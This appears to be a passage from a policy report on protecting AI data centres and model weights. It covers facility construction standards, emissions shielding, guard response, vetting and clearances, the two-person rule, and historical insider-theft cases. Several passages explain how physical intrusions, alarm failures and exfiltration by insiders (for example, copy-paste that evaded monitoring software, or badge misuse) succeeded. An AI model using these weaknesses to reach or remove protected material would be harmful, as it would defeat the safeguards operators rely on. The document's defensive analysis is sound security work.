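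How quickly guards must respond depends on how staff store classified material. In closed storage, staff keep all of it in government-approved safes when it is not in use, and guards have 15 minutes to respond. In open storage, material stays out in the room, and guards have five minutes, or 15 if the SCIF has security in depth.

The specifications don't explain these numbers, but the construction rules suggest a reason. An intruder who breaks into a closed-storage room still has to open a safe, while in open storage the wall is the last barrier. The rules for SCIFs abroad treat a wall with mesh or plywood as five minutes of protection against forced entry, the same time guards have to respond. Outer layers justify a longer response time because someone may detect the intruder at the fence, well before he starts to break through the wall.

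This reasoning depends on early detection. Most of the sensors are inside the room, so an intruder may finish the five-minute job of cutting through a wall before any alarm sounds. The guards' five-minute response would then begin when he is already among the machines. Copying terabytes of model weights would probably take him longer than that, but he could pull out a storage drive in seconds.

A working server hall has to count as open storage because staff can't lock thousands of running machines in safes. A developer who builds on an isolated site without security in depth therefore needs reinforced walls and guards who can reach every part of the hall within five minutes.

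### The intrusion at Y-12

A break-in at a nuclear weapons plant showed that alarms achieve little if the people monitoring them do not respond. Early on 28 July 2012, three activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee. They defaced the building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium and beat on its wall with a hammer, but did not get inside. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the country's most secure sites.

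The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent a guard to look. One officer checked the area with a movable camera, which policy did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders although they appeared in the picture. Another silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Officers who heard the intruders hammering assumed the noise came from maintenance workers, who often arrived at night without warning.

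The first guard to arrive noticed the activists only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender. He then let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until his supervisor came.

A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders got in had also been out of order for about six months. Managers had rated cameras "security significant" when they could have rated them critical, so repairs could wait. Another broken feature, which the report doesn't name, would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

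Y-12 had come to rely on guards to make up for broken equipment. A senior official told the DOE Office of Inspector General that this practice, along with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The guard contractor had also ended nightly patrols inside the site because of budget pressure. A different contractor ran the security equipment, so no single company was responsible for making the alarms and the guards work together.

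Federal overseers had missed all this. Their quarterly reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments and rated the site highly. Two months before the break-in, a separate federal review had correctly found a high probability that the system would detect intruders, but it covered only the alarms.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained in *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle* that the only person to suffer afterwards was the guard who had stopped the activists. His response was poor, but he was not to blame for the broken camera or the cancelled patrols. The follow-up audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), found that the site had spent over $50 million on upgrades but still had no comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security systems (quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops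 the Ball on Security Upgrades*).

Y-12 is especially a warning for AI campuses, where construction and repair crews work at all hours. Hammering at three in the morning will usually be a contractor, but guards still need to go and look. They also need an up-to-date list of who is working where.

### How equipment leaks information

A spy may be able to collect information from a computer without entering the building. Changing electric currents create radio waves, and cables and metal cases can act as antennas. If the waves vary with the data, someone with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct some of the data. A telephone or power line that runs beside a cable carrying secrets can also pick up a faint copy of the signal and carry it out of the building. TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on these unintended signals and for the standards that control them.

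Distance is the simplest defence. In open space, radio power falls to about a quarter each time the distance doubles. Specialists therefore look at the "inspectable space" around the equipment, roughly the area in which the owner could find and remove an eavesdropper. Military bases have plenty of it, and the Department of Defense normally asks for no TEMPEST measures on American bases beyond keeping classified and unclassified equipment apart. A SCIF may need more if it shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant, or if it is close to a foreign organisation. A dual-use site can easily meet one of these conditions, and a new civilian tenant could change the assessment of a long-standing military hall.

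Designers leave a gap between "red" equipment and cables, which carry unencrypted classified information, and "black" ones, which carry encrypted or unclassified information. The gap is meant to stop red signals from leaking onto black lines that leave the building. Optical fibre helps because it carries signals as light and, if the cable has no metal parts, does not conduct stray current.

Where distance and separation are not enough, builders can put metal foil in the walls and shielding on the floor and ceiling. The foil and shielding must connect electrically, without gaps, and the doors need conductive seals. A metal pipe through the shield could carry signals out, so builders by default fit a non-conducting section or connect the pipe to the building's electrical ground within six inches of the wall. Air ducts get a short non-conducting section and sometimes a waveguide, a set of metal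 channels that let air through but block radio waves below a certain frequency.

Power lines need filters, which pass the slowly alternating mains current and block the much faster signals that data produces. An uninterruptible power supply (batteries and electronics that bridge power cuts) inside the secure area may make filters unnecessary.

A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews each project and recommends the most cost-effective of these measures. The accrediting official must approve expensive ones such as shielded rooms, so designers may not add every measure as a precaution. When a TEMPEST weakness can be linked to a location, the government classifies it as at least Confidential. An uncleared company next door therefore cannot learn what the specialist found, even if the same problem affects its own building.

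It is hard to judge from public information how much a spy could learn from an AI cluster's emissions. Thousands of processors running at once may drown out one another's signals. But an encryption key is tiny compared with a model's weights, and a spy who recovered the key could decrypt a copy of the weights obtained elsewhere.

The rules are unsettled. In October 2025 the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that new requirements for built-in radio shielding would force many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to be completely rebuilt. But the government withdrew its demand for formal upgrade plans in May 2026, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, which the property firm Cushman & Wakefield wrote to advise contractors. The 2021 specifications remain in force, but a revision is expected and may also apply to existing SCIFs. Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, building and accrediting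 a SCIF takes 12 to 24 months or longer, so the rules could change before a hall begun today opens.

### Fitting the rules to an AI data hall

These rules suit offices and equipment rooms. The Department of Defense sets the minimum size of a telecommunications room at 10 by 8 feet, and warns that computer rooms may produce five times as much heat per square foot as an office. A large AI site draws hundreds of megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat.

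Fences, reinforced walls and perimeter sensors cost less per server in a larger hall because the perimeter grows more slowly than the floor area. If two halls have the same shape and one has 100 times the floor area, its outer wall is only ten times as long. Mesh and plywood are also cheap. Soundproofing matters less too, because staff can ban classified conversation among the machines and hold it elsewhere. The doors are then exempt from the acoustic rules, so the hall can have roll-up doors for deliveries.

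An air-cooled hall needs larger openings as its power use grows. A hall that uses 100 megawatts and cools itself with outside air that warms by 12°C needs about 7,000 cubic metres of air a second. At a speed of 5 metres a second, that takes some 1,400 square metres of intake openings, and as much again for exhaust. The operator can put bars over openings that size but must inspect them, and a shielded hall would need waveguides over the same area. Water that warms by 10°C can carry the same heat through pipes with a total cross-section of little more than one square metre in each direction. Liquid cooling therefore makes a hall much easier to secure, although leaks and pump repairs bring in more technicians.

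Filtering the electricity is harder. At 480 volts, a common level in American buildings, 100 megawatts requires about 120,000 amperes in each of three conductors. That would take some 300 filters rated at 400 amperes each. Uninterruptible power supplies could replace many of them, but the supplies, their batteries and the people who maintain them would have to be inside the secure area. Filters also let slow changes in power use through, so someone with a meter on the supply could probably see when a training run starts or stalls, though not what the model has learned.

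Shielding covers the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, so its cost grows roughly with the area of the hall. Each new pipe or cable that passes through the shielding is another possible gap. Shielding a smaller room, or only the racks that hold the most sensitive material, would usually be cheaper than shielding the whole hall.

Construction is a bigger problem than materials. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers that American companies and citizens build SCIFs in the United States, but also accepts permanent residents and certain other protected people. Using anyone else requires extra precautions. General construction workers in the United States do not need clearances, so the site depends on identity checks, searches and inspections. In its criteria, the Pentagon suggests photographing pipes, insulation and shielding before workers cover them up. One security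 manager can check every wall of a small SCIF this way, but a site with thousands of workers would need a large staff or have to check only a sample of the walls.

AI companies also tend to open a campus in stages. The rules for renovations require barriers between construction workers and operations, and an AI developer might need those barriers for years while it trains models in one hall and crews build the next.

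Frequent repairs also make it difficult to run a SCIF by rules that assume a small, stable group of occupants. If 5 per cent of 100,000 processors fail each year, technicians replace about 14 a day, as well as cables, pumps and power supplies. Each job brings a part and a person through the door, and uncleared technicians need an escort.

Two alarm rules suit AI halls particularly badly. The first requires the intrusion alarm to protect a SCIF when it is unoccupied, but an AI hall may never be unoccupied. Three technicians at one end of a huge hall count as occupants even though they cannot see the other end. Cameras would help, but the second rule, from the Department of Defense, bans them inside the perimeter, presumably because they could record secrets on desks and screens. The intelligence specifications allow video monitoring with precautions and the accrediting official's approval,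 and a hall of closed server racks is a good candidate for that approval.

The second is the limit on false alarms, which is one every 30 days for each separately controlled section of the system. In a hall with 50 sections, guards could respond to 50 false alarms a month without the system exceeding that limit. Given what happened at Y-12, an operator should also set a limit for the whole site.

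### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Gulf data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS said the strikes damaged two data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Iran later claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

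Six months after the drone strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore some of its customers' data. Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. In Bahrain, the damage affected several zones and effectively took the whole region offline. Customers in the Emirates who kept a copy in a second zone could recover their data, but in Bahrain a copy in a second zone might not have been enough.

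ICD 705's specifications protect SCI against stray signals, observation and disclosure to unauthorised people, and help guards detect break-ins. They do not address this kind of attack, so an accrediting official can approve a SCIF whose roof would not stop a small drone. Separate Department of Defense building standards cover terrorist attacks, but chiefly to protect the people inside. Under those standards, backup power and other spare systems depend on the needs of each mission. Accreditation is therefore little indication of whether a training run could survive an attack, and neither set of rules requires air defence.

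The United Arab Emirates is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Burying the servers would protect them from small drones, but most of the cooling equipment, generators and power lines would have to stay on the surface, where damage to them could still stop the servers from running.

Distant backups are a cheaper way to protect data, but they don't preserve computing capacity. For a frontier developer, they also conflict with secrecy, because a second site with weaker walls or slower guards would be an easier target for thieves. On a dual-use campus, a military tenant may attract an attack that also destroys neighboring civilian machines, whose owners may not know what work made the site a target.

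## Clearances, vetting and the two-person rule

Walls and alarms do little against someone who is allowed inside. A site guards against insiders with vetting, which should keep untrustworthy people out, and with rules that limit what anyone can do alone. Suppose a contractor wants to hire a system administrator for the military building in the campus example, where a model trains on Secret data.

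### One administrator's clearance

A contractor's employee cannot apply for a clearance herself. Her employer must sponsor her, and under the Code of Federal Regulations she may not see classified information until the government has approved the company.

She then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The government is introducing a shorter form, but it was used only a few hundred times between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. The report also found that the government sends back 2.9 per cent of cases for faults such as missing fingerprints, and that each case takes an average of 12.5 days to fix.

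DCSA, the agency that inspects defence contractors, also carries out about 95 per cent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. For a Secret clearance, investigators mainly search criminal, credit and government records, and interview people if something looks wrong. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know her.

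An adjudicator then compares the results of the background investigation with the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which cover matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information and the misuse of computers. There is no pass mark, and the circumstances matter. A debt that the applicant is repaying counts less against her than a smaller one that she hid, and an old offence counts less than a recent one. The adjudicator must refuse the clearance if any doubt remains.

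Once cleared, a person signs a non-disclosure agreement. Under the need-to-know rule, the project then decides which systems they need and limits their privileges on each. Seniority does not exempt anyone from this rule, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*.

### American and British levels

The Department of Energy (2020) mostly issues its own L and Q clearances, but it also lists ordinary Top Secret, Secret and Confidential ones.

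| Level | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Secret information | Records, plus interviews if needed |
| US Top Secret | Top Secret information; SCI needs further approval | Records and interviews |
| Energy Department L | Secret information, but nuclear weapons data only up to Confidential | As for Secret |
| Energy Department Q | Top Secret information and nuclear weapons data at all levels | As for Top Secret |
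| UK Counter-Terrorist Check | Unescorted access to some sensitive sites, but not regular access to SECRET material | Identity, criminal and Security Service records |
| UK Security Check | Regular access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | The same records and a credit check |
| UK Developed Vetting | Regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET | The above, a detailed review of finances, and interviews |

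British employers first apply a baseline check of identity, right to work, job history and unspent convictions, which is not a clearance. The Counter-Terrorist Check could be useful at a shared site because it suits people, such as cooling technicians, who work near sensitive material but don't need to read it. British vetting is more open to foreigners than the American system, which gives full clearances only to US citizens. It depends largely on how long someone has lived in the UK, although departments reserve some posts for British citizens.

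### How long clearance takes

An initial Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes 197 days on average, according to the latest DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Opening the case takes 21 days, the investigation 59 and adjudication 117. Top Secret takes 243 days (20, 97 and 126 for the same stages). Adjudication takes longer than the investigation in both cases, so hiring more investigators would not remove most of the delay.

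Older figures look better partly because they covered only the fastest 90 per cent of cases. Government-wide averages can also mislead contractors because, as ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains, they include large numbers of military recruits. The Performance Accountability Council put the average Top Secret investigation at 82 days between April and June 2026, about two weeks below the contractors' figure but still far above the government's 45-day target.

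Historical trends in clearance times are less reliable. GAO checked a sample of timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 86 per cent of them inaccurate, a third by at least 20 per cent. Many of the figures the government gave Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated the waiting time.

Intelligence agencies take longer to clear applicants, at nine to 12 months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*, which adds that an existing clearance may not shorten the wait. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination. Delays affect cyber defence too. In September 2026, about 250 prospective employees of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

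DCSA expects AI to help speed up background checks. In June an official described using it to make "little tiny decisions" that a human then reviews (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The averages above suggest that AI has so far saved time in only some cases or steps, if at all.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 per cent of workers in vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before the process ends, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The administrator might spend those months on unclassified machines, but she could not use the Secret system without an interim or final clearance.

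### Continuous vetting

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people every few years. DCSA ended these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting. Automated searches of criminal, financial and other records alert security staff when, for example, an administrator is arrested or runs up a large debt, and the staff decide whether to investigate.

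This should reveal an arrest within days instead of years, but only if somebody follows up on the alert. During the same April-to-June quarter, the number of alerts waiting for an investigator to resolve them rose from 9,000 to 27,000. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for these cases. Some of these people keep working in trusted positions but cannot move to a new contract. DCSA also sometimes contacts an employee without telling the company's security officer, who is more likely to know where the employee is and whether she still works there.

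Record searches will miss a cash bribe, a private grievance or a threat to a relative abroad. They also do not yet cover everyone at a shared site. The government does not plan to offer continuous vetting for low-risk positions until September 2027, and the programme covers a company's commercial staff only if they hold clearances or government-related posts. The council rated its own progress on managing personnel risk as "poor", largely because of delays in improving continuous vetting.

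### The Human Reliability Program

Some nuclear jobs require more than a Q clearance. The *Human Reliability Program* (10 CFR Part 712) covers people who handle, guard or transport nuclear explosives or large amounts of weapons-usable material. It also covers people who know the weaknesses of the systems that protect these items in transit.

The programme assesses fitness as well as loyalty. Every year a supervisor reviews each participant's behaviour, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them, a manager evaluates the results and a security specialist reviews their file. They also take a formal psychological test at the start and every three years after that. Participants take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and must report for testing within two hours of being notified. Anyone with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 per cent or more is sent home for 24 hours.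 After five days of sick leave, participants must see one of the programme's doctors or psychologists before resuming normal duties.

Colleagues must also report worrying behaviour in one another. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them from these duties at once and bar them from the most sensitive areas, even under escort. Temporary removal is not itself a reason to cut their pay. This matters because people who expect to lose their income may hide an illness or a drinking problem.

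Officials can extend the programme to other posts that could significantly affect national security, so an administrator of weapons simulations might qualify. But the site manager must first consider whether tighter controls would make the extension unnecessary. The programme applies only to the Department of Energy and its contractors, so the AI company in the third building could copy parts of it but not enrol its staff.

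Most of these checks look for impairment, and a healthy, sober and solvent spy could pass them. Some posts also require a counter-intelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council showed why such tests are a poor way to screen a large workforce. Its example assumed a workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies, and made optimistic assumptions about the test's accuracy. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. A more lenient test would flag about 40 innocent people but miss eight spies. Any method of searching for a few spies among thousands of honest employees has some version of this problem.

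The programme's legal future is slightly uncertain. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would have made Part 712 expire after five years unless officials extended it. The department withdrew that rule in July but is still pursuing the change through ordinary rulemaking, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

### What a second person can and cannot stop

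Cleared people have stolen secrets, so sensitive sites also use the two-person rule. Nobody may be alone in a room with the protected equipment. The lock opens only after two authorised people identify themselves, and an alarm can sound if one of them leaves. Software applies the same rule to commands by holding an administrator's request until a colleague approves it. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue lists this control as "dual authorization". A site can also split an encryption key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

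An AI hall needs the two-person rule for both physical access and system commands, because an administrator at a desk elsewhere can copy a checkpoint over the network and a technician in the hall can pull out a drive.

The rule works well against one dishonest person. Suppose a site has 50 administrators and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being willing to steal. The chance that at least one is willing is about 4.9 per cent, but the chance that at least two are is only about 0.12 per cent, some 40 times lower. (The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, since nobody knows the real rate.)

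Real conspirators are not independent, however, because an intelligence service that has recruited one administrator can ask him who else is in debt or unhappy, and then arrange for the two to work together. Random pairing helps because, with 50 administrators, two particular people would share about one shift in 49. It does not help much if the thieves can wait, or if one of them controls the rota.

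Inattention is a more ordinary problem. In August 2007, US Air Force crews at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing that the missiles carried no warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours, although several people should have checked the missiles. When one person does a task and another checks it, each may take less care because they trust the other.

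The American government's definition of two-person integrity requires each person to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so the presence of two people is not enough. This is hard in AI training, where one short command may run thousands of lines of code. A guard cannot judge that command, and neither can an administrator who sees only the name of the file. The approver has to read the code, and the system has to run exactly the version that she read.

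If a proper review under the two-person rule takes ten minutes, 60 requests would take one reviewer ten hours, and she would start approving them without checking them properly. A site would do better to reserve the rule for a short list of dangerous acts, such as copying weights or checkpoints out of protected storage, changing access rights and switching off logs. It also needs an emergency procedure, and someone has to review each use of it afterwards, or staff will use it to avoid the rule.

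### Builders, technicians and civilian users

Many people at a shared site will never have a clearance. Foreign researchers usually cannot get one, although the government can give a non-citizen with a rare skill a limited authorisation for specific information up to Secret, excluding Restricted Data. The government also does not clear people as a precaution. A climate scientist on a neighbouring machine has no need for classified information, so nobody has grounds to sponsor her, even if a deeper check would help the military tenant.

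Vendor technicians who are citizens with clean records may still lack clearances because their employers do no classified work. The federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile lets an eligible operator sponsor a regular supplier, but this helps little when a pump fails at night and the only specialist works for another firm.

Construction brings in far more people, many of them for only a few weeks. Contractor clearances take more than six months, so a plasterer could finish the job before being cleared. The identity checks and searches that sites use instead are much weaker protection against a foreign intelligence service.

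Classified sites escort uncleared visitors. Staff cover or remove secret material and warn colleagues before the visitor enters, and a cleared employee stays with the visitor throughout. This can stop the visitor from wandering off, reading a screen or photographing a rack.

An escort cannot reliably stop a skilled technician from doing harm as part of the job. The escort may watch him replace a circuit board without knowing whether the new board is genuine, or connect a laptop without understanding what it sends. Remote work can have the same problem. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by cleared "digital escorts" in the United States. The escorts entered the engineers' commands, but some lacked the expertise to tell whether the commands were harmful. Microsoft stopped using China-based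 engineers for this work within days of the report.

Escorting also takes a lot of staff time. A hall that replaces 14 processors a day would need 28 escort-hours a day if each job took two hours, which is manageable. A building site with 1,000 uncleared workers and one escort for every five would need 200 escorts at once. A site can avoid most of this escorting by finishing construction before it brings in anything secret, but a campus that opens in stages cannot.

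### Should AI companies' researchers have clearances?

People who want the government to vet AI companies' staff argue that a private employer cannot vet them adequately alone. Federal law bars most private companies from giving employees polygraph tests. Disability law restricts medical questions, so a company could not simply copy the Human Reliability Program's yearly examinations. Discrimination law generally forbids employers from rejecting people for their national origin, and often for their citizenship, unless a law or government contract requires it. A company also cannot search counter-intelligence files to check whether an applicant has met a known foreign agent.

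The government also has a large advantage in scale. ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 contractor enrolments in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of DCSA's total for its main version of the service. The Performance Accountability Council says these searches keep finding useful information that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. It has not published how many spies they have caught, so the figures are better evidence of how many people the vetting covers than of how well it works. Thiergart and colleagues propose five private vetting tiers for AI developers but leave open whether any private scheme could withstand the most capable states.

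The first objection to a citizens-only rule is that many AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, some of these people have since become American citizens, and the sample includes university researchers. Even so, a citizens-only rule would exclude a large part of the field, and naturalised citizens with close relatives abroad could face longer investigations.

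Clearance delays are harmful because AI advances quickly. Contractors wait an average of eight months for a Top Secret clearance. According to an estimate RAND cites, better training methods halved the computing needed for a given result in about the same time. The council acknowledges that vetting has also led many qualified candidates to give up on government work, but it gives no figure. Nobody appears to have measured how many AI researchers would leave a company that required clearances.

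The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) addressed both vetting and clearance delays in its response to the 2025 AI Action Plan. Bill Anderson-Samways wanted the Pentagon to vet and monitor everyone involved in building its secure data centres, including staff of companies new to defence work. Cara Labrador warned that in a crisis the government could not wait months for hiring and clearance, and suggested a reserve of AI experts who already had clearances. A reserve would shorten the wait for those experts but would not help foreign citizens or people nobody had thought to include.

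The two sides are partly talking about different people. A company that keeps most researchers from copying its weights, as at RAND's SL3, doesn't need to clear them all. It could concentrate clearances on the few dozen administrators, security staff and hardware specialists who could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards. An eight-month wait for clearance is tolerable for a small group whose jobs the company can plan in advance. This approach would do less to protect training methods, because researchers need to know them to do their work.

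Even that small group faces a legal obstacle, because a clearance exists to give access to classified information and a commercial training run normally contains none. Commercial nuclear power stations offer a precedent. Federal rules require their private operators to investigate and psychologically assess anyone who will have unescorted access to vital areas, and to watch for changes in behaviour afterwards. The law also gives the operators access to FBI criminal-history checks. Congress could create a similar system for people with access to frontier weights. Foreign citizens could then qualify case by case, though investigators would still struggle to check the background of someone who had lived in a country whose government refuses to answer their questions.

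## How insiders stole secrets and how monitoring tries to catch them

Vetting cannot predict what a trusted employee will do with a particular file, so sites also monitor their staff. Six American cases between 1993 and 2023 show how monitoring can fail. Three happened at one nuclear weapons laboratory, two elsewhere in government and one at Google.

### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee worked on computer codes in X Division, the part of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that designs thermonuclear weapons. His job gave him good reason to open the files behind the designs. In 1993 and 1994 he gathered 19 collections of these files on the classified network, moved them to an unclassified network that outsiders could reach over the internet, and copied most of them onto portable tapes. He was still making tapes in 1997. The files came to more than 800 megabytes, or about 400,000 pages.

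Lee's copying was deliberate. Attorney General Reno and FBI Director Freeh (2000) told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that it took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. Lee had to override safeguards against accidental transfers, and he removed classification markings from documents.

The laboratory's monitoring system flagged Lee's transfers in the first year, 1993. *NADIR* describes how the system compared a weekly profile of each user's activity with rules written by experts and reported suspicious behaviour to security auditors. But it was flagging about 180 users a week, and many scientists were moving data at the time because of a change in the computer system. An official who knew about the alert about Lee neither acted on it nor told counter-intelligence staff.

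The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) describes later chances to catch Lee. In 1994 the FBI began investigating him after hearing that he had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software, but did not examine his computer. In 1997 the Justice Department turned down the FBI's request for electronic surveillance. In December 1998 contractors gave Lee a polygraph test and wrongly reported that he had passed, and the FBI nearly closed the case. Lee later told investigators that the missing tapes were in his office on the day of the polygraph.

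The government learned of the copying in March 1999, about six years after it began. Investigators had been looking for whoever gave China information about the W-88 warhead. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, but never with espionage. The government kept him in solitary confinement for nine months, then accepted a guilty plea to one count. The judge apologised to Lee and said the executive branch had misled the court.

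Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh defended Wen Ho Lee's plea agreement as the best way to find out what had happened to seven missing tapes and to further copies that Lee admitted, at the last moment, to having made. They also feared that a trial would expose weapons secrets. They insisted that the files were Secret Restricted Data, but the Congressional Research Service's *China* describes the information as not classified at the time.

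Congress responded with the Counterintelligence Reform Act of 2000, which changed how the government handles espionage investigations. Los Alamos restricted transfers of large files from classified to unclassified systems.

### Missing drives and a backpack of documents

Those restrictions did not protect drives that a person could carry. On 7 May 2000, with a wildfire approaching Los Alamos, members of a nuclear emergency team went to secure two hard drives in an X Division vault and found them gone. The drives held technical information on American and Russian nuclear weapons. They may have been missing since 28 March, and the last full inventory was in January, according to Route Fifty's *Top officials promise to solve mystery of disappearing, reappearing drives* (2000).

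Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000) reported that 26 team members had unrestricted access to the vault and that the team waited nearly three weeks before telling the laboratory's director that the drives were missing. On 16 June investigators found the drives behind a photocopier, in a room they had already searched repeatedly. In the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, an official said that whoever had them was probably afraid to come forward. The FBI gave up after seven months without finding a culprit or any evidence of espionage, according to IT World Canada.

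Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) lists encrypting classified drives among several new measures the Energy Department announced. The laboratory also introduced bar codes and sign-out sheets. The bar codes caused an expensive false alarm in 2004, when Los Alamos virtually shut down to look for two missing disks. The AP's *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) explains that staff had recorded bar codes for the disks, but the disks had never existed.

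Two years later a real theft went unnoticed. Jessica Quintana had access to many classified documents because she worked for a contractor that was archiving them. On 27 July 2006 she printed some pages, copied other files onto a thumb drive and took everything home in a backpack, according to the Justice Department's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information*. The police found the material on 17 October, when they answered a call at her home and searched it. The Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant* cites a figure of 408 classified documents, which the newspaper could not verify.

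The Washington Times (2006) reported that Los Alamos had banned flash drives, but a written ban does not disable USB ports. The Energy Department's inspector general found that the laboratory's computer safeguards were not working as intended. Security policies were missing, ignored or unevenly applied, according to the summary in Fox News (2015). In January 2007 the energy secretary removed the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, partly because of this case.

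### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii in 2012 and 2013, for much of that time as a system administrator. Administrators need wide access to keep networks running, and Snowden used his to collect files unrelated to his job. According to an NSA memo to Congress, he also captured a colleague's password when the colleague typed it into Snowden's computer. He took the files out on removable media.

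The House Intelligence Committee later put the number of documents Snowden copied at about 1.5 million, though his supporters dispute that figure and he gave journalists far fewer. The copying went on for about a year and became public in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish the documents and Snowden, by then in Hong Kong, identified himself. The United States charged him under the Espionage Act, but he settled in Russia and has never stood trial. His disclosures started a public debate about surveillance, and in 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

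The NSA applied the two-person rule to its administrators and said it would cut their number by about 90 per cent. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. Automation can replace some administrators, but people who lose privileges can no longer fix things as quickly, so managers have reasons to delay the cuts.

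### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job came with a Top Secret clearance and access to SCI, although it did not require him to read intelligence reports. Starting in 2022, he shared secrets about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. He first typed out the contents of documents and later posted photographs of printed pages. The leak lasted about a year, until the pages spread to other websites and the press noticed them in April 2023.

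His supervisors saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him in October to stop looking into it. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him reading material unrelated to his job. The Air Force inspector general found that several people knew part of this, and that some deliberately failed to make the full report the rules required. Some feared that security officials would overreact. A proper report would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

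Teixeira pleaded guilty and received 15 years in prison. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon tightened its control of Top Secret documents and set up a central office to deal with insider threats.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. He stole information about the centres, including details of Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information would help someone build the machines that produce model weights, although it did not include any weights.

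The thefts began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. The Wire China, which covered the trial, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages. A member of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting removed details, such as authors' names and folder locations, that the monitoring software used to recognise internal documents.

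During this period Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. While he was in China in December 2023, an intern used his badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work. His laptop's network address showed he was in China, but nobody at Google noticed the mismatch.

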